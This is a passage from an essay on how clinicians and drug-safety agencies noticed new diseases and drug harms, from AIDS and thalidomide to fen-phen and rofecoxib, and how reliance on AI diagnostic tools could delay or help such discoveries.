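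A worker from the city's Huanan seafood market arrived on 27 December with the same findings, and tests ruled out influenza. Zhang Jixian reasoned that a whole family was unlikely to have the same lung disease unless it was infectious. She told the head of the hospital that day, and the hospital told the district disease control centre. More patients came in, and on 29 December the hospital reported to the city and provincial health commissions. The city sent its hospitals an emergency notice the next afternoon. By then Zhang Jixian had isolated her patients and bought canvas to use as protective clothing.

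Zhang Jixian's hospital also found the link to the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey points out in a preprint on the early cases (Worobey (2022)) that Wuhan's clinicians first identified patients by their signs and symptoms, before anyone suspected the market. Staff at Zhang's hospital then noticed that four of their first seven patients worked at the market. Because the staff had not been looking for market workers, the proportion was real evidence about the source.

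The question of who first reported the outbreak became political. Li Wenliang, a doctor whom the authorities reprimanded for "disrupting public order", warned an online chat group on 30 December that seven patients had tested positive for SARS. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, said in an interview that she had posted a diagnostic report naming a SARS-like coronavirus the same day. The interview had vanished from the Chinese internet by the time the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* covered her account. Li, Cui and Zhang argue that Zhang Jixian deserves the credit and that Li Wenliang "just blew the whistle", but their letter is hardly neutral, since it also praises her for putting the party's interests first. Chinascope describes the local, provincial and central authorities as each trying to clear their own name, and the Wuhan party newspaper as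 promoting Zhang Jixian's story.

The dates nevertheless support Zhang Jixian. Worobey, writing from outside China in an article that Medical Brief reprinted, also concluded from media reports that her hospital was the first to alert the health authorities. Zhang made the earliest known formal report, and Li Wenliang and Ai Fen warned colleagues three days later based on laboratory results. Their warnings show a second route to the discovery. If Zhang had been on holiday, those results would probably have exposed the outbreak within days.

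*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the Wuhan outbreak with Shanghai's 2013 outbreak of H7N9 bird flu. Counting from the first patient's admission to hospital, the first report reached a local disease control centre on day 20 in Wuhan and on day 6 in Shanghai. In Shanghai, too, a doctor became suspicious because two patients belonged to the same family. The Wuhan figure is uncertain because it assumes that the first patient entered hospital on 8 December, one of two conflicting dates for the first case. Whichever date is right, Zhang Jixian was responsible for almost none of the delay.

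Later delays had little to do with diagnosis. The political scientist Dali Yang says in China Books Review's *How Covid Wasn't Contained* (2024) that clinicians saw the resemblance to SARS from the beginning, while officials studiously avoided mentioning it in public. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* (Dai and Wang, 2020) reports that the authorities had still not determined on 19 January whether the virus could spread between people. One family's scans had suggested more than three weeks earlier that it could, so a better diagnostic tool would not have helped with this delay.

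In December 2019, an image classifier would probably have correctly labelled the couple's scans "viral pneumonia". A language model would have suggested influenza first and, after the negative test, other viruses. These might well have included SARS, which had been in the literature for 16 years. But the model probably wouldn't have suggested a CT scan for the couple's son, who had no symptoms, and a tool designed to avoid needless tests would have advised against one. Pneumonia in two elderly people in winter was easy to explain until the son's scan made it much harder.

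### Where the time went

The delays in the three histories fall in different places.

| Disease | Earliest case found afterwards | Somebody saw that the cases did not fit | First report to a health authority | Cause identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 1978 | Early 1981 | By early May 1981 | 1983 |
| Hantavirus pulmonary syndrome | December 1992 | 14 May 1993 | 14–17 May 1993 | June 1993 |
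| COVID-19 | 1 or 8 December 2019 | 26 December 2019 | 27 December 2019 | Early January 2020 |

In all three histories, it took longer for anyone to notice the disease after the first known case than to report it once noticed. For hantavirus, the first interval was about five months and the second at most three days. AI will lengthen the first interval if it makes clinicians less likely to notice anomalies, but that interval is also where it could save the most time by making them more alert. The comparison is rough because investigators identified the earliest cases retrospectively and may have missed older ones. Some of the first interval was also unavoidable, since one or two patients rarely form a pattern.

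### Why these cases stood out

Most of the patients who aroused suspicion were people whom doctors expected to be well. The death of a young runner whose lungs fill with fluid needs explaining in a way that pneumonia in an 85-year-old does not. The Wuhan couple were the exception, and their illness looked strange only because of what doctors found in their son's lungs. A new disease that mainly affected frail people and killed them slowly would have been much more likely to be mistaken for a known one.

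The patients also had something visible in common, such as a household, a workplace or a social group. LSU Law Center suggests that AIDS might have gone unrecognised for several more years if the same few cases had been spread through the general population. Instead, they occurred among gay men, a group well known to specialists in sexually transmitted infections. This misled doctors for a while about who was at risk, but it helped them to see that the cases were connected.

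Finally, somebody was in a position to see several cases. Ford saw requests from the whole country, Malone was called to deaths that different doctors had handled, and Tempest was the person colleagues rang for advice. A diagnostic tool that handles one patient at a time cannot compare cases in this way, however extensive its medical information, but the company that runs it might be able to. OpenEvidence now answers questions from hundreds of thousands of clinicians, so it receives a stream of requests similar to Ford's but far larger. That could be a great advantage over 1981, provided that a person or program also examines the questions for patterns.

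All three discoveries also had more than one observer. Gottlieb in Los Angeles, doctors in New York and Ford in Atlanta noticed AIDS separately, and the Pulitzer Center reports that Worobey traced the first 20 COVID-19 patients to three Wuhan hospitals. This fits a model in which several people each have an independent chance of noticing a new disease better than it fits the popular picture of a lone brilliant doctor. If Gottlieb had accepted a familiar explanation, somebody else would probably have discovered AIDS somewhat later. If all of these people had accepted it because they relied on the same tool, the delay could have been much longer.

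### The discoveries that nobody remembers

These histories are a biased sample because people write them only about anomalies that somebody eventually recognised. They leave out cases where a doctor was puzzled by a patient but let the matter drop.

HIV shows how much clinicians can miss. LSU Law Center mentions antibodies in stored samples from as early as 1969 and possible sporadic cases in the United States from 1965, and geneticists have since estimated that the epidemic strain reached the country in about 1970. Curran and Jaffe describe about 7,000 gay men in San Francisco who joined a hepatitis study from 1978. When the first few developed AIDS in 1981, 30% of the group already had HIV. Extrapolating from this group suggests that 200,000 to 300,000 people were infected nationwide at the time of Gottlieb's report on five patients. Most of them did not yet feel ill, so their doctors had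 nothing to notice. This delay is a weakness of any system that relies on sick people coming to a clinic, whether a doctor or a machine examines them.

Hammett and Bronson (2016), in *Unrecognized "AIDS" in Monkeys, 1969-1980*, found that monkeys in the United States had outbreaks of the infections typical of AIDS from the late 1960s, but nobody recognised a syndrome at the time. They attribute this partly to a poor understanding of how such diseases work and to the lack of any evidence that retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, infected humans. An AI trained on the science of 1975 would have learned the same assumptions.

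Many anomalies remain unexplained even when people investigate them. Minnesota runs a programme that tests samples from unexplained deaths and critical illnesses that look infectious. Zaki and colleagues report that between 2006 and 2011 the state's two systems for such cases found a cause in only 29% of those with a sample to test. Most of the rest were probably known infections that the tests missed, but a new disease could be among them.

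Memory adds a further bias, because much of what is known about these discoveries comes from obituaries, anniversary articles and the recollections of people who were proved right. Such accounts are fairly reliable on dates and documents, but they probably make the decisive clue seem more obvious than it was. Butler joked that many people now say they knew all along that the cause was a hantavirus. He had not known, and he found Peters's remark in his own notes only years later.

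Some discoveries begin with genetic data rather than an unusual patient. In 2020 David Beck and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health described VEXAS syndrome, a severe inflammatory disease that mainly affects older men, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They started with the genetic sequences of more than 2,500 people with unexplained inflammatory illnesses and searched about 800 related genes for mutations that several patients shared. Three men had mutations at the same point in a gene called *UBA1*. After finding these mutations, the researchers compared the men's symptoms and found that they were alike. They then found more patients, bringing the total to 25.

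Clinicians would have struggled to make this connection. The men had different combinations of fevers, inflamed cartilage, rashes and blood disorders, and many already had diagnoses that explained part of their illness. The mutation arises in blood-forming cells during a person's life, so it does not run in families. Computers are much better than people at searching thousands of genomes for a shared fault, and VEXAS is strong evidence that some new diseases are easier to find this way. But the search depended on doctors who had judged that these patients' illnesses were not fully explained and had referred them for research. If a tool had led doctors to accept the partial diagnoses, some of those men might not have been included in the collection.

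## Case histories of drug harms, and of false alarms

To discover a drug harm, somebody has to connect an illness with a medicine. The patient may have taken the medicine years earlier, got it from a different doctor or forgotten about it, and the medicine may be considered safe. Thalidomide was considered safe, and many of the mothers who took it did not remember doing so.

### What the nurses in Sydney saw

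The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and the British company Distillers sold it in Australia as Distaval. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of children born with severe defects at more than 10,000. The best-known defect is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing.

William McBride, an obstetrician at Crown Street Women's Hospital in Sydney, heard about the drug from a salesman in September 1960 and began giving it for severe morning sickness. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a 2023 book by Jennifer Vanderbes, reports that from the start of 1961 nurses saw a surge of miscarriages, many with odd malformations, and realised that the women were all McBride's patients. They told the night supervisor, a midwife named Patricia Sparrow,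 who told McBride. He delivered babies with severely malformed limbs on 4 May, 24 May and 8 June, and all three died.

The nurses looked after several obstetricians' patients, so they could compare the cases by doctor. John Newlinds, who ran the hospital, had also noticed that its malformation rate was three times the national average, but he sorted the same cases by the mothers' addresses, which he was pinning to a map. He kept the map secret because a cluster near the nuclear reactor south of the city might cause panic.

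Sparrow may even have identified the drug. The Australian Women's Register's *Sparrow, Pat* cites the journalist Norman Swan, who wrote in 2018 that Sparrow had noticed McBride prescribing thalidomide for nausea when the other obstetricians did not. But her role became public only much later, through former staff. She was reluctant to take credit, and McBride mentions only her distress in his memoir. Nobody can now be sure how much she had worked out by June 1961.

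McBride checked the three mothers' notes and found that he had given all of them Distaval. Three cases were already strong evidence of something unusual, though not of its cause. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year, and McBride had seen no phocomelia there in seven years of practice. If nobody else there had seen a case either, there had been none in about 28,000 births, and by the rule of three the true rate was unlikely to be above 1 in 9,000. The hospital delivered about 400 babies in the five weeks from 4 May. Even at that rate, the chance of three or more cases among them was about 1 in 80,000.

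Newlinds took the drug out of the hospital pharmacy on 13 June, but it stayed in use elsewhere for five months. McBride's contact at Distillers thought the idea preposterous, because doctors in other countries had used the drug for years without noticing anything. A professor of pharmacology refused to test it on animals. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz said in a 1992 lecture, reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, that the only reports of how McBride's colleagues and the company's Australian staff reacted are conflicting and undocumented. Distillers' Liverpool office received the warning on 21 November.

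McBride's three-paragraph letter appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December, after thalidomide had left the British market. He reported severe multiple abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies of women who had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for abnormalities of any kind. He ended by asking whether other readers had seen similar babies. UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) reproduces the letter.

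### Lenz and the mothers who forgot

German doctors had far more cases, but took longer to suspect thalidomide. The first affected child was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug went on general sale. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home for his wife. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a child with phocomelia, and could find no similar case in a Bavarian institution's records going back to 1913. Two doctors presented two more cases in September 1960. A year later another doctor, Wiedemann, reported 13 limb defects in ten months, compared with four in the whole of the 1950s. By then doctors no longer doubted that there was an epidemic and were looking for its cause.

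In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker almost identified thalidomide, called Contergan in Germany, as the cause of the epidemic of birth defects. Five of his 20 case histories mentioned the drug, but he dropped the idea because somebody had told him, wrongly, that Americans used it widely, and America had no such epidemic. Lenz had asked one mother for a full account of her pregnancy and received a list of ten drugs that did not include Contergan.

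On 11 and 12 November, two families mentioned Contergan to Lenz. *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, in Scientific American, reports that the second father already suspected the drug because he had read that it damaged nerves. The James Lind Library instead credits a mother who had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. In both accounts, the drug's effects on nerves led to the discovery of a later harm. A Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had described four patients with nerve damage in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* in December 1960. McBride also remembered that letter, and reports of nerve damage helped make the US regulator Frances Kelsey wary of approving the drug.

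Lenz eventually found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected children had taken thalidomide. This was persuasive, but he had no comparison group, and many pregnant women might have taken such a popular sedative anyway. According to the University of Pittsburgh, Weicker found that 34 of 50 mothers of affected children had taken it, compared with 2 of 90 mothers of other children. The odds of exposure were about 94 times as high among mothers of affected children.

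The other 16 mothers reported no thalidomide, and such gaps worried experts. As late as April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, doubted that the drug was the cause, since some mothers of affected children denied taking it and some who had taken it had healthy babies. But some remedies contained unlisted thalidomide, and people forget single tablets. One mother did not at first remember the sedative she had taken on the day of her father's funeral. The drug was also dangerous for only about two weeks of pregnancy, so women who took it at other times could have healthy babies. A 1965 study by Edelgard Nowack, available in *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014), placed the external damage between days 34 and 50 after the last period.

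Medical records were not much better than memory. Of Nowack's 945 files, only 82 were complete enough to use. In one, the hospital had recorded two tablets during a ten-day stay, but the mother said she had been given a tablet every night except one. A search of such records would have missed many exposures that Lenz could discover by visiting families and asking again.

Counting malformations would have revealed the thalidomide epidemic only if the categories were narrow enough. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new defects in 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns, and no increase in other kinds. If 1.5% of babies normally have some abnormality, the total would have risen only to about 1.7%. A clerk or a program that recorded every case as "congenital malformation" could easily have missed the epidemic.

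Lenz warned Grünenthal by telephone on 15 or 16 November and told a paediatricians' meeting on the 18th that a drug, which he did not name, might be responsible. The company's representatives threatened legal consequences if his accusations were false, and at a meeting on 24 November they offered only a warning label. A newspaper published the story on the 26th, and the company then withdrew the drug. The withdrawal came about two weeks after Lenz first suspected the drug, but more than five months after McBride did and almost five years after the first affected birth. The epidemic ended about eight months later, as expected if the drug had caused it.

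If Weicker had consulted a language model in the summer of 1961, he might have found out that thalidomide was not on sale in America. But the model's training data would have included published studies reporting that the drug was exceptionally safe, so it would probably have ranked thalidomide low on a list of suspected causes.

### A cancer two decades later

Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, harmed their children, whose medical records were separate from their mothers'. An estimated 2 to 4 million American women took it while pregnant. Herbst (2015) recalls in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* that their newborns looked normal. In the late 1960s, doctors in the Boston area treated eight young women for clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that was rare even in old women.

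The James Lind Library credits a patient's mother with the idea that diethylstilbestrol (DES) taken during pregnancy was linked to vaginal cancer in daughters. Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* instead describes how the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst noticed the link in conversations with patients and their mothers, and how his colleague Howard Ulfelder reported similar findings. The accounts could both be true, since a mother could have suggested the link to either man. Only the mothers could easily have known both that they had taken DES and that their daughters had cancer.

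Herbst, Ulfelder and the epidemiologist David Poskanzer then compared each patient with four women born at the same hospital within five days of her. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug, and none of the other 32 mothers had. If the seven exposed mothers had been spread at random among the 40, the chance that all seven would be patients' mothers would have been about 1 in 2.3 million. The study also found a weaker link between the cancer and the mother's bleeding in pregnancy and earlier miscarriages. Doctors prescribed the drug for these problems, so the condition being treated could in theory have caused the cancer.

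A study following women who took the drug might easily have missed the cancer, because it affects only about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, at an average age of 19. The researchers looked at 675 treated pregnancies at another Boston hospital and found one case. About half of those babies would have been girls, so the expected number was only about a third of a case. Doctors discovered the link because the tumour was otherwise so rare that eight cases stood out. The daughters' higher rate of breast cancer after 40 was much harder to notice because breast cancer is common, and establishing it took long follow-up studies.

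### Leaking heart valves in young women

In December 1994 Pam Ruff, who performed heart ultrasounds at a hospital in Fargo, North Dakota, saw leaking valves in two relatively young women. Such leaks were rare before age 50. Prairie Public's *Finding Fen-Phen* (2004) reports that both women were taking fen-phen, a combination of the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine, and that Ruff told one of them, "I think it's those pills." The cardiologists she approached were not convinced at first.

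Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota found the problem separately. According to a July 1997 *New York Times* article quoted by Dartmouth, a surgeon there, Hartzell Schaff, asked a patient with a damaged valve whether she had taken another drug. She had not, but she mentioned fen-phen. The clinic's pharmacy knew of no reports linking the diet drugs to valve damage. As more patients appeared, the cardiologist Heidi Connolly spoke to Jack Crary in Fargo and learned that he had similar cases.

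*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) described 24 women with heart valve disease, aged 44 on average, who had taken the two drugs for about a year. The valves of those who needed surgery looked like valves damaged by certain tumours that release serotonin, a chemical messenger that fenfluramine also affects. This resemblance made fenfluramine a much more plausible cause than the 24 cases alone could have done. The journal released the findings in July, before publication, and fenfluramine, which had been sold in the US since 1973, left the market there in September.

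This harm was striking only on an ultrasound. A family doctor could easily have attributed breathlessness to obesity in a woman being treated for it, and most affected patients were not even breathless. *Fenfluramine and Phentermine and Cardiovascular Findings* (2000) found that the risk increased with the length of treatment, but that patients typically had a mild leak that caused no symptoms and, at most, a murmur. Doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 1996, according to NEJM Clinician (1997), so even a modest risk could have affected many people. A database that combined ultrasound results, age and prescriptions could have shown the excess if somebody had thought to search for it.

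### Clots with too few platelets

The harm from adenovirus-vector COVID-19 vaccines, which use a modified cold virus to deliver genetic instructions to cells, came to light within weeks. In early March 2021, Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's vaccine after a nurse died of a clotting disorder. In April, Greinacher and colleagues published 11 cases from Germany and Austria in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The patients' median age was 36, and they fell ill 5 to 16 days after vaccination. Nine had clots in the veins that drain the brain, and six died. In the same journal, a Norwegian group led by Nina Schultz reported five more patients among about 130,000 vaccinated people.

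The clots attracted more attention because these patients also had very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Doctors would have expected a shortage of platelets to cause bleeding instead. Specialists knew this combination as a rare reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but the patients had not received heparin before they fell ill. Greinacher's group tested for the antibody responsible for the heparin reaction and found it. Knowing about the heparin reaction therefore helped them to recognise a new disease. It also affected treatment, because doctors would ordinarily have given heparin for the clots.

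The first official counts used too broad a category. On 11 March the European Medicines Agency noted that it had 30 reports of clots among almost 5 million vaccinated people, no more than expected without a vaccine. A week later it looked specifically at clots in the brain's veins in people under 50 within 14 days of vaccination, and found 12 reports when it would have expected about 1.35. These reports could have been in the database all along without standing out until doctors described what to count.

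The most likely mistake was to dismiss the early symptoms, since headaches are common after vaccination. Doctors could also have attributed the clots to COVID-19, which causes them too. But the vaccination date was usually on record, and millions of people had the same vaccine at once while doctors and the public watched for problems more closely than they do with most new drugs.

### Heart attacks that looked ordinary

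Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999, mainly for arthritis. Many of the people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one saw nothing unusual. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. This explanation was plausible, and it helped keep the drug on the market for four more years.

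A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in people who had had bowel polyps. Bresalier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 that the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 1.50 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on the placebo. A doctor with 50 such patients on rofecoxib would have seen about one extra event every three years, too few for anyone to notice in practice. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of this trial.

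Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005, partly from a large American insurer's records, that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure far exceeds the number of children thalidomide harmed worldwide. Rofecoxib's harm had almost none of the features that made the other harms noticeable.

| Harm | Striking to an observer | Rare without the drug | Delay | Easily mistaken for |
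|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb defects (thalidomide) | Yes, at birth | Very | Nearly 8 months | An inherited defect |
| Vaginal cancer (diethylstilbestrol) | Yes, because of the patients' age | Extremely | About 19 years | Irregular periods, at first |
| Valve damage (fen-phen) | Only on ultrasound | Yes, under 50 | Months to years | Effects of obesity |
| Clots with low platelets (vaccines) | Yes, after a blood test | Very | 5–16 days | A normal vaccine reaction, at first |
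| Heart attacks (rofecoxib) | No | No | Months to years | Ordinary heart disease |

### McBride's second accusation

McBride later wrongly accused another morning sickness drug, Debendox, of causing birth defects. According to UNSW Embryology, he tried to show the effect in 1981, his work led to a case over falsified data, and later research found no link. A tribunal struck him off the medical register in 1993.

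Even without the fraud, Debendox would have attracted false suspicion from honest observers. At the peak of its use, perhaps a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it, under the name Bendectin. With about 3.6 million births a year and McBride's own background rate of 1.5%, about 13,500 babies a year would have been born with abnormalities to mothers who took the drug, by chance alone, so any obstetrician could have found several. Thalidomide had caused a defect that doctors hardly ever saw otherwise, whereas the abnormalities blamed on Debendox were mostly familiar ones.

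The manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 1983 as lawsuits mounted. Kutcher and colleagues (2003) later compared US sales with national statistics and found that birth defects did not become less common after sales stopped, but hospital admissions for vomiting in pregnancy doubled. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013, after the false alarm had deprived women of a useful treatment for three decades.

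Most mistaken reports do much less damage, and it is hard to say how many are mistaken. In 1982 G. R. Venning followed up first reports of suspected reactions that four leading journals had published in 1963. He judged 35 of the 47 that rested on anecdote to be clearly correct. But in 2006 Loke and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* that 52 of 63 suspected reactions published in five journals in 1997 had received no further detailed evaluation.

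These results don't contradict each other. Some reports need no formal study, for instance when a rash appears within minutes of each dose and stops when the patient stops taking the drug. Venning could count such a report as correct even if nobody had run a trial. Loke's 52 reports were untested, but not necessarily false. Venning's figure probably overstates the reliability of clinical observation as a whole, because editors had already rejected weaker reports. It should not be applied to the much larger number of suspicions that doctors send to regulators. Like the histories of new diseases, it also leaves out whatever nobody noticed.

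### What one observer can find

An individual is most likely to notice a drug harm when the drug greatly multiplies the risk of something rare. In McBride's figures from 1963, 14 of 41 babies exposed to thalidomide in the first 16 weeks had skeletal limb defects, compared with 52 of 21,485 other babies, a risk about 140 times as high. A few alert people could hardly miss an effect that large. Rofecoxib roughly doubled a risk that was already substantial, and one doctor could not reliably detect that, however alert.

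Observers are also good at noticing combinations that nobody has thought to count, and at learning facts that aren't in any record, such as a tablet taken at a funeral or a drug that the patient's mother took. They tend to miss harms that develop slowly, cause no symptoms or resemble the illness being treated. They may also wrongly blame a widely used drug for a common problem, as happened with Debendox. Large databases are better for common events because researchers can use them to compare thousands of people who take a drug with similar people who don't, but they depend on complete records and sensible categories.

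If AI makes clinicians less attentive, it is therefore most likely to delay the discovery of harms like those of thalidomide and the vaccines, which people have been good at finding. It could hardly make clinicians worse at noticing heart attacks caused by a painkiller, and a program that searches records could detect such harms when doctors would never have reported them. Ruff's experience suggests that the program could also help in cases between these extremes. In 1994, she had two patients and a suspicion. If she had been able to search other hospitals' ultrasounds for women under 50 who took the same pills, she might have convinced the cardiologists well before 1997.

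## What the records of drug safety agencies show

National drug safety agencies collect spontaneous reports so that a suspicion like Pam Ruff's can be compared with similar ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds one of the largest collections in the world. Lakhan (2026) analysed more than 32 million of its reports in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*. Such records are good evidence of how much drug safety still depends on somebody noticing an odd reaction, but they are much weaker evidence about AI because no study appears to have compared them before and after clinicians began to use it.

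### From a report form to a warning

Patients and clinicians can report a suspected reaction directly to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on. Reporting is voluntary for American clinicians, except for some reactions to vaccines. The FDA (2024) describes what happens next in *Best Practices for FDA Staff*, a manual for the people who review the reports.

Coders enter the adverse events in each report into the database as terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, according to the FDA's website. Statistical checks then count these terms. A condition that nobody has named has no term, so coders have to enter its separate symptoms or the nearest known disease. The reporter's own account stays in the file, and reviewers learn most from reports in which it is detailed, but as of 2024 the FDA's public dashboard left it out.

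To look for signals, reviewers generally go through a drug's new reports every week during its first three years on the market. For most older drugs, they check each week only for reactions they have already decided to watch, and run a statistical search of all the reports at least once a year. They also screen the medical journals weekly. An unexpected reaction to a drug that has been on sale for 20 years could therefore go unnoticed for months until the statistical search, unless a doctor publishes the case.

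When a possible signal turns up, reviewers retrieve similar reports and judge whether the drug caused each reaction. They consider the timing, including whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed it. They also ask whether related drugs cause the same reaction, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether another disease or medicine could be responsible. According to the FDA, nobody has validated any of the methods for standardising these judgments. One well-documented report is occasionally enough to show that the drug was the cause, for instance if the reaction is very rare and is usually caused by a drug.

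A confident wrong diagnosis could mislead reviewers who are assessing whether a drug caused a patient's illness. If a report on a patient with liver damage mentions viral hepatitis, reviewers have an explanation other than the drug. They may also accept a health professional's diagnosis even if the report gives no criteria for it, to avoid losing useful reports. The agency then couldn't tell whether the doctor had worked out the diagnosis or taken it from a chatbot.

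Finally, a team of specialists combines the reports with prescription figures, published studies and trial data, and decides what to do. The usual action is to change the drug's label, the official information for prescribers. The FDA can also warn the public, require a new study, restrict how doctors prescribe the drug or withdraw its approval. If the evidence is too weak for any of these, reviewers keep monitoring the drug.

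### How a shared tool could hide a signal

The statistical search mostly relies on disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on the other drugs in the database. Agencies use it because they rarely know how many patients had the event without reporting it, so they cannot calculate the true risk. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. If *a* of a drug's *A* reports mention the event, and *c* of the *C* reports on all other drugs do, the ratio is (*a*/*A*) ÷ (*c*/*C*).

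Suppose 12 of a drug's 1,000 reports, or 1.2%, mention a rare liver inflammation. The same inflammation appears in 0.3% of all other reports, so the ratio is 4. If the drug had nothing to do with the inflammation, about three of its reports would mention it, and the chance of 12 or more would be roughly 1 in 14,000. This pair would easily meet a common rule that flags a drug and an event when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports mention both, and a further test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

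Now suppose most clinicians use the same diagnostic tool, and it leads them to record nine of the 12 cases under a more common diagnosis. Three reports of X remain, or 0.3%, so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears. Seven changed diagnoses would be enough to bring the ratio below 2.

The nine reports would still be in the database, but they would be hard to find. If the more common diagnosis makes up 2% of all reports, the drug would have about 20 such reports without these nine. Adding them brings the total to 29, a ratio of 1.45, which the rule would not flag either. This also assumes that clinicians still send the reports, and many would not, because a doctor who thinks a patient has an ordinary disease has no reason to report the drug.

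The ratio falls to 1 only if the tool affects reports for this drug more than reports for other drugs. If it led clinicians to change three quarters of the diagnoses of X regardless of what the patient was taking, X would fall to 0.075% of the other reports and the ratio would still be 4. But there would be only three reports of X for this drug, compared with 0.75 expected by chance, and the probability of three or more occurring by chance is about 1 in 25. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of events contains many coincidences of that size.

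Other statistics take account of small numbers of reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the information component, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate. A common version adds 0.5 to both counts and uses logarithms to base 2. For 12 reports against three expected, it gives 1.8, with a lower 95% limit of about 0.9. For three reports against 0.75 expected, it gives 1.5, with a lower limit of about −0.6. Analysts usually want the lower limit to be above zero, so the second case isn't a signal by this measure, even though the proportional reporting ratio is the same in both.

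| What clinicians record | X among the drug's 1,000 reports | X among other reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 cases as X | 12 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Seven as something commoner | 5 | 0.3% | 1.7 |
| Nine as something commoner | 3 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Three quarters as something commoner, for every drug | 3 | 0.075% | 4 |
| Six cases of X that they used to mislabel, as well as the 12 | 18 | 0.3% | 6 |

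A tool could plausibly affect reports about some drugs more than others. A tool that has learned from drug labels will probably suggest X if the patient takes a drug that is well known to cause it, but is more likely to suggest something else if nobody has yet linked the drug to X. Reports of X would then continue for the drugs already known to cause it but dwindle for the new one, making the new harm especially hard to discover. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. The outcome in the last row of the table is also possible, because a good tool might recognise a rare inflammation that most doctors had been calling hepatitis.

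The FDA tells its reviewers that a low ratio does not show that a drug is safe. An editorial, *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, notes that the ratio depends as much on how people report as on the drug, and recommends repeating an analysis in another country's database to tell the two apart. This is sensible advice, but it will work less well if doctors in both countries use the same AI tool.

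### Where the evidence against drugs has come from

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reports a search for all such withdrawals since 1950, whether by a company or a regulator. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008. The 35% is based on nine drugs out of 26, so the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 54%.

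The review cannot show that clinicians' observations are becoming obsolete, because it graded the best evidence that existed before each withdrawal and did not record who noticed the harm first. If a doctor noticed a reaction and a trial then confirmed it, the drug counts under trials, so the 71% is not the share of harms that clinicians discovered. As researchers run more trials and large studies, the share of withdrawals that rest on case reports will fall, even if clinicians still notice every harm first.

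An earlier review by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), comes closer to showing who noticed the harms. It found 95 drugs that were withdrawn partly or wholly because of deaths. The published reports of deaths came from physicians for 72 of these drugs (76%) and from clinical trials for only two. Deaths are harder to overlook than most harms, so physicians may have played a smaller part in discovering milder ones.

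Both reviews also suggest that noticing a harm sooner does not guarantee faster action. For half of the drugs in the 2016 review launched after 1960, the first report of the reaction was published within about four years of launch, and withdrawal typically took another three years. The time from launch to first report has become shorter for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently done so. Onakpoya and colleagues found no sign that a quicker first report led to a quicker withdrawal.

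Most newly discovered harms lead to a label change, and the drug stays on sale. Researchers with access to the FDA's internal files traced this process for the 22 new drugs the agency approved in 2008. Over ten years they found 189 new safety issues, affecting 18 of the drugs. Reports in the FDA's database triggered 15% of the discoveries overall, but 69% of those in the first year after approval. The manufacturers' own safety databases triggered 32% overall.

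The 15% probably understates what people noticed, because manufacturers' databases typically include reports from doctors and patients too. The first-year figure matters more for AI, because clinicians have little experience of the drug during that year, and a language model trained before the launch has only trial data on its effects. If a doctor asks about a symptom and the model answers that the drug doesn't cause it, the only evidence may be that nobody in the trials had it. These were only 22 drugs from a single year, and the pattern might be different for others.

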